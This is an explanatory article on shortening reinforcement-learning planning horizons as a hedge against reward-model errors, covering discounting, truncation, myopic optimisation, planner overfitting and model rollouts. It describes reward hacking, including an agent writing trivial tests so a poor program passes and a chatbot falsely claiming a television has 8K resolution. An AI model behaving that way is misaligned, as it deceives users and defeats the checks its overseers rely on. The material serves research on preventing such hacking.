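# Shortening the planning horizon as a hedge against flawed reward models

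## Reward models, planning horizons and three ways to shorten them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring its actions. The agent receives a numerical reward for each action, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a game such as Go, the rules determine the reward. No such rules define what people want from a chatbot or a software-writing agent, so developers often train a scoring function on human judgements. That function contains mistakes, and an agent trained hard against it can learn behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

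One proposed hedge against a flawed reward model is to shorten the planning horizon used in training. Some ways of cheating a score take several steps, starting with a move that raises the score only later. If later rewards give no credit to earlier moves, training does not reinforce that first move. Many useful plans also start with a move that brings reward only later, so a shorter horizon may keep the model from learning those too.

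### Agents, episodes and return

At each time step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, such as a game of chess, a trip through a maze or a conversation. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

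An action that earns no reward itself can still be the best one available if it leads to states where the rewards are high. In chess, giving up a piece can win the game ten moves later. Training finds such moves by passing credit backwards from a late reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. Shortening the horizon reduces the credit that reaches those earlier actions but doesn't change the rewards themselves.

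### Learning a reward from comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe for language models. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that gives a single number, then learns to score replies so that the scores predict the choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

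P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. The scores estimate how people would rank replies, based on a limited and noisy set of comparisons.

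Problems start when developers train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, which is the true reward plus an error. Suppose a reward model is almost exactly right about 999 possible replies and overrates the thousandth by five points. Its average error is tiny, and a test on randomly chosen replies would probably miss the problem, but a search for the highest score may well pick the thousandth reply. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made while optimisation concentrates on the places where it is badly wrong.

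Training also changes the replies that the reward model has to score. The reward model learned from replies written by an earlier policy, and the new policy writes different ones, some of a kind that no rater ever saw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the reward model's score usually keeps rising while true quality falls, with the gap widening as the policy drifts from the data used to train the reward model. This stage of training is called overoptimisation. The resulting behaviour is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines as maximising the stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Long-winded or repetitive answers that score well but annoy people are a familiar example.

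Developers already have a standard way to penalise policies that stray too far from the one training began with. This penalty limits how much the behaviour can change, regardless of when rewards arrive. A shorter horizon limits only how far ahead rewards count, so developers can use the two together.

### The discounted return

The commonest way to set how far ahead training looks is to multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step it lies in the future:

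G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If every reward equals 1 and the run never ends, the sum is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, the same total as counting the first ten rewards in full and ignoring the rest. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. This is why people usually say, as shorthand, that γ = 0.9 means a planning horizon of about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 means one of about 100.

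Rewards beyond the nominal horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps still count. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9, and a reward a hundred steps away keeps 37% at γ = 0.99. In both cases, more than a third of the total weight lies at or beyond the nominal horizon.

Behaviour also does not change steadily as γ falls. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. An agent with a very low γ takes the left branch because the 50 hardly counts, and an agent with a very high γ takes it because the loss cancels the gain. In between, the best policy under discounting goes right, because the gain counts for noticeably more than the loss one step later. Shortening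 a long horizon part of the way could therefore put the agent in that middle range and make it behave worse than before.

### Three levers

Discounting is one of three ways to shorten the planning horizon. The table shows how much weight a later reward has in training the first action of a run.

| Steps until the reward | Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Run stopped after 10 rewards | Each step on its own |
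|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, but never to zero. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 0.5% of its weight, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance still adds about 5 points now. If an error in the reward model makes a distant reward large enough, discounting may not stop the planner from pursuing it.

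Truncation stops each run after a fixed number of steps, giving full weight to the rewards up to that point and ignoring later ones, however large. Actions near the cutoff get credit for fewer rewards. If every run stops after ten steps, the first action gets credit for nine later rewards and the ninth for only one. Many systems add an estimate of the rewards the rest of the run would have produced. If that estimate is learned from the same reward model over longer runs, it brings back the distant rewards along with the model's errors in them.

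Another option is a rolling window, which credits each action with the rewards from the next M steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with discounting because the window weights nearby rewards highly and excludes rewards past the limit. Those later rewards still have some influence, because they affect what the agent will do a few steps from now, which in turn affects the return inside the present window. The paper also constructs a three-step problem in which an agent looking one step ahead collects a return of 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead collects −91.

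The remaining way to shorten the planning horizon is to set a boundary and give actions no credit for rewards that come after it. Myopic optimisation trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The boundary can also lie between episodes, so that the agent gets full credit for whatever happens within an episode and none for effects on the next. How well this works depends on what developers count as one step or one episode. A step might be a move on a grid, a single message or an entire computer program, and this method cannot prevent a scheme that fits inside one step.

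All three levers change what training rewards, which does not necessarily limit what the agent can do. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that myopic optimisation removes an incentive to learn long schemes, and do not guarantee that an agent will never carry one out.

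### Planning, evaluation and feedback horizons

Researchers use "horizon" for at least three quantities. A chatbot that helps people buy a television shows the difference. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shop with such a chatbot and simulated customers. In one case, the customer wants 8K resolution, but none of the televisions on offer has it. The chatbot can admit this or falsely claim that one does.

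- The planning horizon is how much of what comes later counts when training adjusts the chatbot's present message. It might be that message's own rating, or the ratings of the whole conversation.
- The feedback horizon is how much the customer has seen, or imagines, when giving the rating. A customer who rates the chat as it closes is guessing about the television. One who rates it after delivery knows.
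- The evaluation horizon is how long the researchers follow the customer before they judge the finished chatbot: to the end of the chat, to the delivery, or through a year of use.

Liang and colleagues changed only the feedback horizon. Their true reward was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable set divided by the price paid. When raters gave their ratings at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while the true reward fell below zero. When they saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both rose. These results are not evidence against short planning horizons, because the experiment did not vary the planning horizon.

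The opposite confusion is also possible. Farquhar and colleagues warn against ratings that depend on observed outcomes, because such ratings can restore the incentive for multi-step schemes. Their method, MONA, combines myopic optimisation with an approval reward, a score for how useful an overseer expects an action to be later. The planning horizon is then a single step, though the overseer may consider effects much further ahead. The two groups disagree about when raters should give their scores, but they also worry about different failures. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with plans across several steps, while the other group is concerned with a false claim in a single message.

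The planning horizon often differs from the evaluation horizon, even when nobody doubts the reward. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats the evaluation horizon as part of the problem and the planning horizon as a setting the designer can choose. According to *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021), the usual γ in many simulated robot tasks is 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, although researchers judge the robot over 1,000. Raising γ to 0.999 would close the gap but rarely works well, perhaps partly because estimates of the return become noisier. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a standard learning algorithm, which did best near γ = 0.99 and worse at higher or lower values. A shorter horizon can thus improve results simply by making learning easier, so an improvement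 alone is weak evidence that the shorter horizon prevented reward hacking.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Single-step reward hacking needs only one action. The chatbot that claims 8K resolution gets its high rating for that message. Changing γ doesn't affect this reward, because it arrives in the same step as the action.

In multi-step reward hacking, an early action increases reward only through later ones. Farquhar and colleagues define it as requiring at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. In one of their tasks, an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward if it passes those tests. The agent can earn full reward by writing trivial tests and then a poor program.

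An example with invented numbers illustrates how each lever affects this scheme. Suppose the agent earns 1 for writing either thorough or trivial tests, and its program then earns 0.6 against thorough tests or 1 against trivial ones. At the first step, the honest route is worth 1 + 0.6γ and the hack 1 + γ, so the hack leads by 0.4γ. That lead is about 0.4 at γ = 0.99 and 0.04 at γ = 0.1. Discounting makes the honest route better only if an immediate difference in reward also favours it. If thorough tests earned an extra 0.05 immediately, the honest route would win for any γ below 0.125. Training each step on its own produces a tie, so the agent has no incentive to prefer either kind of test. A good outcome then depends on the score for the first step, or on habits the agent had before training.

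Multi-step hacks may also be harder to catch, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones and each action can look acceptable on its own. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may become more pronounced in agents that take long sequences of actions, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Hacking avoided and ability lost

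Shortening the planning horizon is worthwhile only if it prevents enough reward hacking to justify the loss of useful ability, so an evaluation must measure both. Counting hacks alone would favour an agent too weak to accomplish anything, since it would hardly ever hack. The reward model's score cannot measure the lost ability. Farquhar and colleagues note that a myopic agent will, almost by definition, collect less training reward than an agent trained on the full return, and some of the reward it gives up may come from hacking.

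Both have to be judged by the true reward, using the same evaluation horizon for every agent compared. Even then, the loss depends on the task. In a game of Go against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because people could not have foreseen its value. The reward in Go is exactly right, so the hedge would have sacrificed some performance without protecting against any flaw in the reward.

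## Planning with a model estimated from limited data

For a long time, the usual reason for choosing a short planning horizon was to reduce computation. When an agent has an accurate model of its environment, a shorter horizon tends to produce a worse policy. Jiang and colleagues showed that when the agent has to estimate the model from limited data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy, even if computation is not a constraint. They credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with an earlier result, from 2009, about errors caused by approximations in planning rather than by limited data.

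### Planning in one environment, judging in another

The model in this work is a model of the environment, not a reward model. For each action in each state, it gives the probability of reaching each next state (the transition probabilities) and the average reward. The agent estimates these numbers from its experience and computes the policy that would be best if they were exactly right.

The agent plans with a discount factor γ, but Jiang and colleagues evaluate its policy in the real environment with a larger one, γ_eval. They define the planning loss as the difference in value, under γ_eval, between the best possible policy and the one the agent found by planning in its estimated model with γ, measured at the state where that difference is largest. A shorter planning horizon therefore reduces the planning loss only if it produces a policy that performs better under γ_eval.

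Suppose an action leads to a valuable state 10% of the time, but the agent has reached that state in two of its five attempts, so its model estimates the chance at 40%. An agent that plans far ahead considers all the rewards it expects from that state, and may give up a guaranteed reward to try for them. If the discount factor γ is near zero, the error has little effect because the agent gives those later rewards little weight.

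### A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a flexible method fits chance features of a small data set. One remedy in statistics is to choose from a smaller set of candidates, and their Theorem 1 shows that lowering γ shrinks the set of candidate policies. For fixed states, actions and rewards, this set contains every policy that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 it contains only one policy, barring ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward regardless of the transition probabilities. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state.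 With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The proof that the set only grows uses a slowed-down copy of the environment. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. In the copy, every action leaves the agent in the same state with probability 8/9 and otherwise works as before. Planning with γ = 0.9 in the copy ranks policies exactly as planning with γ = 0.5 does in the original, so the same policy can be optimal at γ = 0.9 too.

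The proof that many policies can be optimal at high γ uses two states that the agent can never leave, one with a slightly higher reward than the other. For any given policy, the environment is set up so that in every other state, the policy's action leads to the better of these two states and all other actions lead to the worse. When γ is close to 1, the endless run of slightly higher rewards outweighs any immediate gain. Any combination of actions in the other states can therefore be optimal in some environment.

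Theorem 1 does not establish whether the count rises steadily with γ or jumps just below γ = 1. A jump would make γ a poor control. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) drew random transition probabilities and collected the optimal policies until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new ones. The count grew gradually with γ, and their fitted curve, 11e^γ − 10, gives 1 policy at γ = 0, about 8 at γ = 0.5 and about 20 at γ = 0.99.

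### The two terms of the bound

Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues puts an upper limit on the planning loss. Write H for the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), and H_eval for the evaluation horizon, 1/(1−γ_eval). With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max · (H_eval − H) + 2 · R_max · H² · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·N/δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and N is the number of policies counted in Theorem 1.

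The first term bounds the value lost by planning over a shorter horizon when the agent knows the environment perfectly. The paper writes it as R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)). The fraction equals 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), the difference between the two horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10, so the short-sighted policy can lose at most 90 times the largest reward.

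The second term is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It shrinks slowly as data accumulate, since quadrupling the data only halves the square root for a given N. It also grows with the square of the horizon, H. One factor of H arises because a wrong probability can make the planner misjudge a whole stream of later rewards, and the other because such mistakes can recur at every step of the plan. Cutting the horizon from 100 to 10 divides H² by 100.

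The first term falls as the horizon lengthens and the second rises, so their sum can be smallest at an intermediate horizon, which moves towards the evaluation horizon as data increases. However, the bound is no use for picking γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, ten samples of each action in each state and δ = 0.05, the second term at γ = 0.9 already exceeds 100 R_max, which is more than any policy could earn. Arumugam and colleagues calculated the bound for problems of this size and found that it was lowest at an intermediate γ only with roughly 50,000 to 900,000 samples. With less data it was lowest at γ = 0, and with more at γ_eval. They also found that intermediate values did best in actual problems far more reliably than the bound suggests.

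### A thousand random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The evaluation γ was 0.99. For each problem, they generated 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with ten random actions per trajectory. Five trajectories give 50 observations for 20 possible state-action pairs, so some pairs might never appear. For those, they set the reward in the model to 0.5 and made every next state equally likely.

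The researchers then planned in each estimated model with eleven values of γ, from 0 to 0.99, and scored the policies in the real problem. The loss was high at both ends of this range and lowest in between. Averaged over all the problems, the best γ lay between roughly 0.4 and 0.65. This is a planning horizon of two or three steps, while the policies were scored over a horizon of about 100. The best γ rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every individual problem. In a related experiment with known rewards, the researchers also scored the policies in the estimated model. The loss measured there kept falling as γ rose, so an agent that used only its own model to choose γ would always have chosen the longest horizon.

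These problems probably suit short horizons unusually well. Each action moves the agent to a random state among half of the states, so a choice has little influence on where the agent will be several steps later. A two-step horizon would do much worse in a maze with one distant exit.

A second experiment limited how many steps ahead the agent planned, instead of using discounting. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, the agent had an accurate simulator but too many possible futures to examine. It sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 of them before each move. For each number of samples, the agent earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Limited search therefore had the same effect as limited experience.

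Outside an experiment, nobody can find the best γ by scoring policies in the real environment. Jiang and colleagues instead tried cross-validation, which plans on part of the data, scores the resulting policy in a model built from the rest, and keeps the γ that scores best. None of the fixed values they compared (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) was best at every data size, while cross-validation came close to the best of them at each size. They warn that it can mislead when data are scarce, because a model built from very few observations contains too little randomness and may make a myopic policy look better than it is.

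Methods other than shortening the horizon can also keep a planner from relying too heavily on its model. Arumugam and colleagues had the agent plan as if a fixed share of its future actions would be random, which makes it harder to fit a policy closely to the model's mistakes. A moderate share worked best, and the best share fell as data accumulated. The plotted results were almost a mirror image of those for γ.

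Better information reduces the need for either remedy. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that face a series of related tasks with little data on each. Its method combines what the agent observes in the current task with an average over earlier ones. In a 10-state example, giving more weight to good prior knowledge of this kind lowered the loss and lengthened the best horizon with the same data on the task. The paper suggests raising γ slowly as the agent sees more tasks.

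### What the theorems assume about the reward

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent knows the true reward function and estimates only the transition probabilities from data. The counting argument depends on this assumption. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the reward could vary as well, any policy could be optimal at any γ, so a low γ would no longer narrow the choice of policies.

Their Theorem 3 drops the assumption and lets the agent estimate rewards from the same n samples. It replaces the count of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels, and so how easily it overfits. The bound's first term is unchanged, and the second still shrinks with more data. For an intermediate γ to be best, the complexity must rise with γ. Jiang and colleagues did not prove that it does, but they measured a clear rise on average across 10,000 random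 problems.

Theorem 3 still covers only sampling noise. Each observed reward is the true reward plus random variation, so the average approaches the true reward as n grows. The theorem doesn't cover errors that repeat in every sample, such as those from a reward model that consistently scores long answers too high.

### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Many agents never build a model of the environment. They learn a value for each state, meaning an estimate of the return from there onwards, and adjust it after every step. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r shifts its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly what a lower γ does in this kind of learning. The error can be rewritten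 as

(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ)·r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the ordinary error for the full discount factor γ_eval, with rewards scaled up slightly. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/2γ. For γ_eval = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 0.49 at γ = 0.5 and 4.45 at γ = 0.1. Lowering γ is therefore the same as keeping the long horizon and penalising large value estimates, apart from a change in the scale of the rewards and the size of each learning step. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it widely against overfitting.

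The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data. States that appear rarely therefore get little penalty, and states that never appear get none, even though the agent knows least about their values. For this reason, Amit and colleagues expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly. Their results on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grid problems matched this expectation. A lower γ helped most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting point affected its later position for a long time.

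In the grid problems, an ordinary penalty on the learned values did about as well as a lower γ. Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots, with at most 200,000 steps of experience and 20 repetitions of every setting. Lower discount factors generally did better when the robots had less experience, and a γ of about 0.99 was best at 200,000 steps. With γ held at 0.999, penalizing the size of the neural network's weights helped less than lowering γ in some tasks and more in others. A developer who is worried only about scarce data can therefore often use a penalty to get the benefit of a shorter horizon without shortening it.

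### Agents that see only part of the state

The theorems above assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Most agents outside simulations, such as robots with noisy sensors, don't. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that these agents lose less by planning over a short horizon than agents that always know their state.

Lefebvre and Durand start from the fact that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing. An agent that knows its environment gains nothing by going beyond it. Below it, the loss from a short horizon depends on how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next and how much the states differ in value. If actions have no effect on what comes next, γ = 0 is good enough. Lefebvre and Durand proved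 that hiding part of the state can only reduce the effect of actions, because an agent that cannot tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both and so has less control over where it ends up. The differences in value usually shrink too, but they can grow if the best policy based on partial information does badly in the underlying problem.

They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and varied how many groups of states the agent could tell apart, using ten, eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell. With one group, when the agent could not tell any states apart, γ = 0 was already optimal. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents for every combination. Without noise, a discount factor of 0.98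 produced the most reward. With moderate noise, some shorter horizons did better than the longest, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. In these cases a short horizon looks good partly because the agent could not have carried out the long plans it rules out.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

An agent with a learned model of its environment, often called a world model, can practise inside that model. The agent picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the agent acts again from the predicted state. A series of these predictions is called a rollout. Because each prediction becomes the input for the next, mistakes accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, 14% of 15-step rollouts would contain a mistake, compared with 63% of 100-step rollouts and more than 99% of 500-step ones. Real models often do worse, because one mistake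 can put the rollout in a state unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) illustrated the problem in *When to Trust Your Model* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recorded 450 steps of hopping and replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions drifted steadily apart, and the hops lost their regular rhythm.

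Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) avoids long rollouts by starting short ones from states the agent has visited. Normally, the agent needs a long rollout to practise the later stages of a long task. If rollouts can start from any recorded state, many short ones cover the whole task. MBPO shortens the rollouts without shortening the planning horizon. The agent still learns values that include distant rewards, and the short rollouts only supply extra experience for learning them.

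Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a policy can do in reality than its branched rollouts of k steps suggest. With terms collected, it is

shortfall ≤ 2 · r_max · [ γ^k · ε_π / (1−γ)² + k · ε_m / (1−γ) ]

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step on the states that the new policy visits. The first part falls as rollouts get longer, since more of the experience then comes from the current policy. The second part rises with every step spent in the model. An extra step lowers the total only while γ^k · ε_π is larger than ε_m. At γ = 0.99, with a model error half the size of the policy change, this gives rollouts of 69 steps. If the model error is as large as the policy change, the best length is zero.

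Janner and colleagues first derived a bound that assumed the worst about how quickly a model loses accuracy as the policy changes. Under that assumption, the agent should never use the model. They then measured the loss of accuracy and found that models trained on more data stayed more accurate under new policies, which made a modest rollout length reasonable.

On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at a single step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts throughout, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps on Ant, a four-legged robot, as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

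Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation, in which a policy earns high returns in the model by exploiting the model's mistakes. This resembles reward hacking, except that the mistakes are about what happens next, not what people want. On Hopper, returns in the model closely tracked returns in the actual environment, and in the other tasks the model tended to underestimate them. The model also predicted rewards, but it learned to do so from correct rewards supplied by the environment.

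### A different horizon for each state

A model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. It may predict a robot's movement across an open floor well but its collisions badly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the horizon vary from state to state. The agent compares each predicted next state with the actual one and learns how much error builds up over different numbers of steps from each starting state. It then calculates values from rollouts of several lengths and gives less weight to those with more expected error.

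Xiao and colleagues tested the idea in a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three of them and returned random positions in the fourth. An agent that always used the same rollout length failed to learn, because the errors from the bad room spoiled its value estimates. The adaptive agent used almost no rollout in the bad room and longer ones elsewhere, and it learned faster than an agent without a model. In simulated robot tasks where the model was still learning alongside the agent, adapting the horizon did not help until they also restricted the model's training to the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors.

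Later methods extend rollouts wherever the model seems reliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) introduced MACURA, which adds a test of the model's reliability to MBPO. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared both methods with a newer one, Infoprop-Dyna, on Hopper. The published settings for MBPO and MACURA stop rollouts after about ten steps. With the limit raised to 100, MBPO's predictions scattered widely. MACURA's stayed closer together at first but not over the full length, while Infoprop-Dyna's remained consistent to the end.

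The way a model is trained also affects how far ahead it can predict accurately. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared two ways of training a model of a robot's movement. One model learned to predict a single step from recorded states, and the other learned from its own eight-step rollouts. On a long forecast in recordings not used to train either model, the first had an error of 3.8 and the second 0.54. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 0.94, so the first model did worse than that simple baseline. At one step, the first model was slightly more accurate than the second, though not consistently across recordings. A model's one-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how long its rollouts can safely be.

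*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies an adjustable horizon to this kind of training. Rollouts stop when the model's estimated uncertainty becomes too high, so they are short early in training and lengthen as the model improves.

### When long rollouts do better

The strongest evidence against keeping rollouts short comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try new actions. Most offline methods combine short rollouts with a penalty on actions that the data doesn't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* and found that short rollouts then caused severe failures.

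A short rollout has to end with an estimate of all the rewards still to come. That estimate can be badly inflated for unfamiliar actions, because nothing in the recordings corrects it. At γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after a 5-step rollout but only 13% after a 200-step one. Longer rollouts replace most of it with rewards that the model predicts step by step, which can be more accurate if the model is good enough.

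To make long rollouts usable, Ni and colleagues trained 100 models on the same recordings and stopped each rollout when their predictions differed too much. The cutoff was a percentile of the differences measured on the recordings. The highest setting allowed differences as large as the largest for any recorded action, and lower settings stopped rollouts sooner. The table shows average scores on four groups of simulated robot tasks.

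| Cut-off for disagreement | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running | Adroit hand tasks | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (longest rollouts) | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90th percentile (shortest rollouts) | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

At the highest setting, in 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest ran for 256 to 1,000. MBPO had trained worse policies or failed with rollouts of these lengths. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts early, the agents' value estimates rose far above what their policies earned.

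Long rollouts matched the best cautious methods in some settings but did worse in others. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, the method averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best competitor, which penalises uncertain actions. Across all the AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competitor that uses a model. The method did best when the recordings were of low quality or covered a fair range of behaviour, and worst when they showed a narrow range. In one narrow Hopper data set, putting a penalty back raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each data set by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only recordings.

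Checking where the models disagree identifies situations that the recordings cover thinly, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all 100 models learned from the same recordings. Long rollouts also don't require a high discount factor. When value estimates are still too high, Ni and colleagues recommend lowering γ.

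## Whether the argument carries over to a wrong reward

The theorems so far do not cover a reward that is wrong in the same way every time. More data does not correct such an error. If raters consistently prefer long answers, more ratings from the same people will reduce the reward model's uncertainty without removing its bias toward long answers.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

The closest theorem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. It looks for a reward that would make the expert's actions optimal, then uses that reward to plan in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with few demonstrations should plan less far ahead than the expert did.

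In their setting, the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the reward or the expert's discount factor, γ_eval. It receives N examples, each a state and the action the expert took there. It then uses a discount factor γ of its own, both to infer the reward and to plan. The loss is again the planning loss, with the expert's policy as the best possible one. With H for 1/(1−γ) and H_eval for 1/(1−γ_eval), as before, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

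loss ≤ 2 · R_max · H² · √( ln(|S|·|Π|/2δ) / 2N ) + R_max · (H_eval − H)

Here |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some reward.

The square-root term is the loss from inferring the reward from few examples. The rest, R_max · (H_eval − H), is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, even with the right reward. The bound of Jiang and colleagues has the same form, except that its estimation loss comes from errors in the transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues prefer an intermediate horizon for the same reason as Jiang and colleagues, which is that a longer horizon allows more policies and so more overfitting.

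They tested this on four kinds of grid, with ten random grids of each kind. Two kinds had rewards only at goal squares. One was a 10 × 10 grid with four goals, and the other was a 15 × 15 grid with six. The other two kinds were 10 × 10 grids containing ten coloured objects. In one, the reward depended on the colour of the object in a square, and in the other it depended on which colours were nearby. The agent had nine actions and moved at random 10% of the time.

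Xu and colleagues adapted two standard algorithms. The linear-programming method searches for a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives. The expert used γ = 0.99 for this method. The maximum-entropy method searches for a reward whose policy visits the same kinds of squares as the expert but is otherwise as random as possible. It plans over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, and the expert's horizon was 20 steps.

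In all four tasks and with every amount of data, both algorithms matched the expert best with a horizon shorter than the expert's. When examples were scarce, the number of squares where the learner's action differed from the expert's generally fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply. The best horizon was long when examples were scarcest, shorter with a moderate number and longer again with more, whereas in the random problems of Jiang and colleagues it simply lengthened with more data. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long horizon helps a learner with very few examples work out where the expert was heading, which it must do to guess the expert's actions in unseen squares, and that this benefit outweighs the overfitting.

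They also chose γ by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the examples. This did almost as well as choosing γ by comparing the learner with the expert in every square, which isn't possible in practice.

These results measure how closely the expert was imitated rather than how much reward was lost, so a harmless detour counts as much as a disastrous mistake if each differs from the expert's action in one square. In the maximum-entropy tests, Xu and colleagues also collected new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps the same, so a 5-step horizon had four times as many random starting points as a 20-step one. Some of the improvement may have come from this wider coverage.

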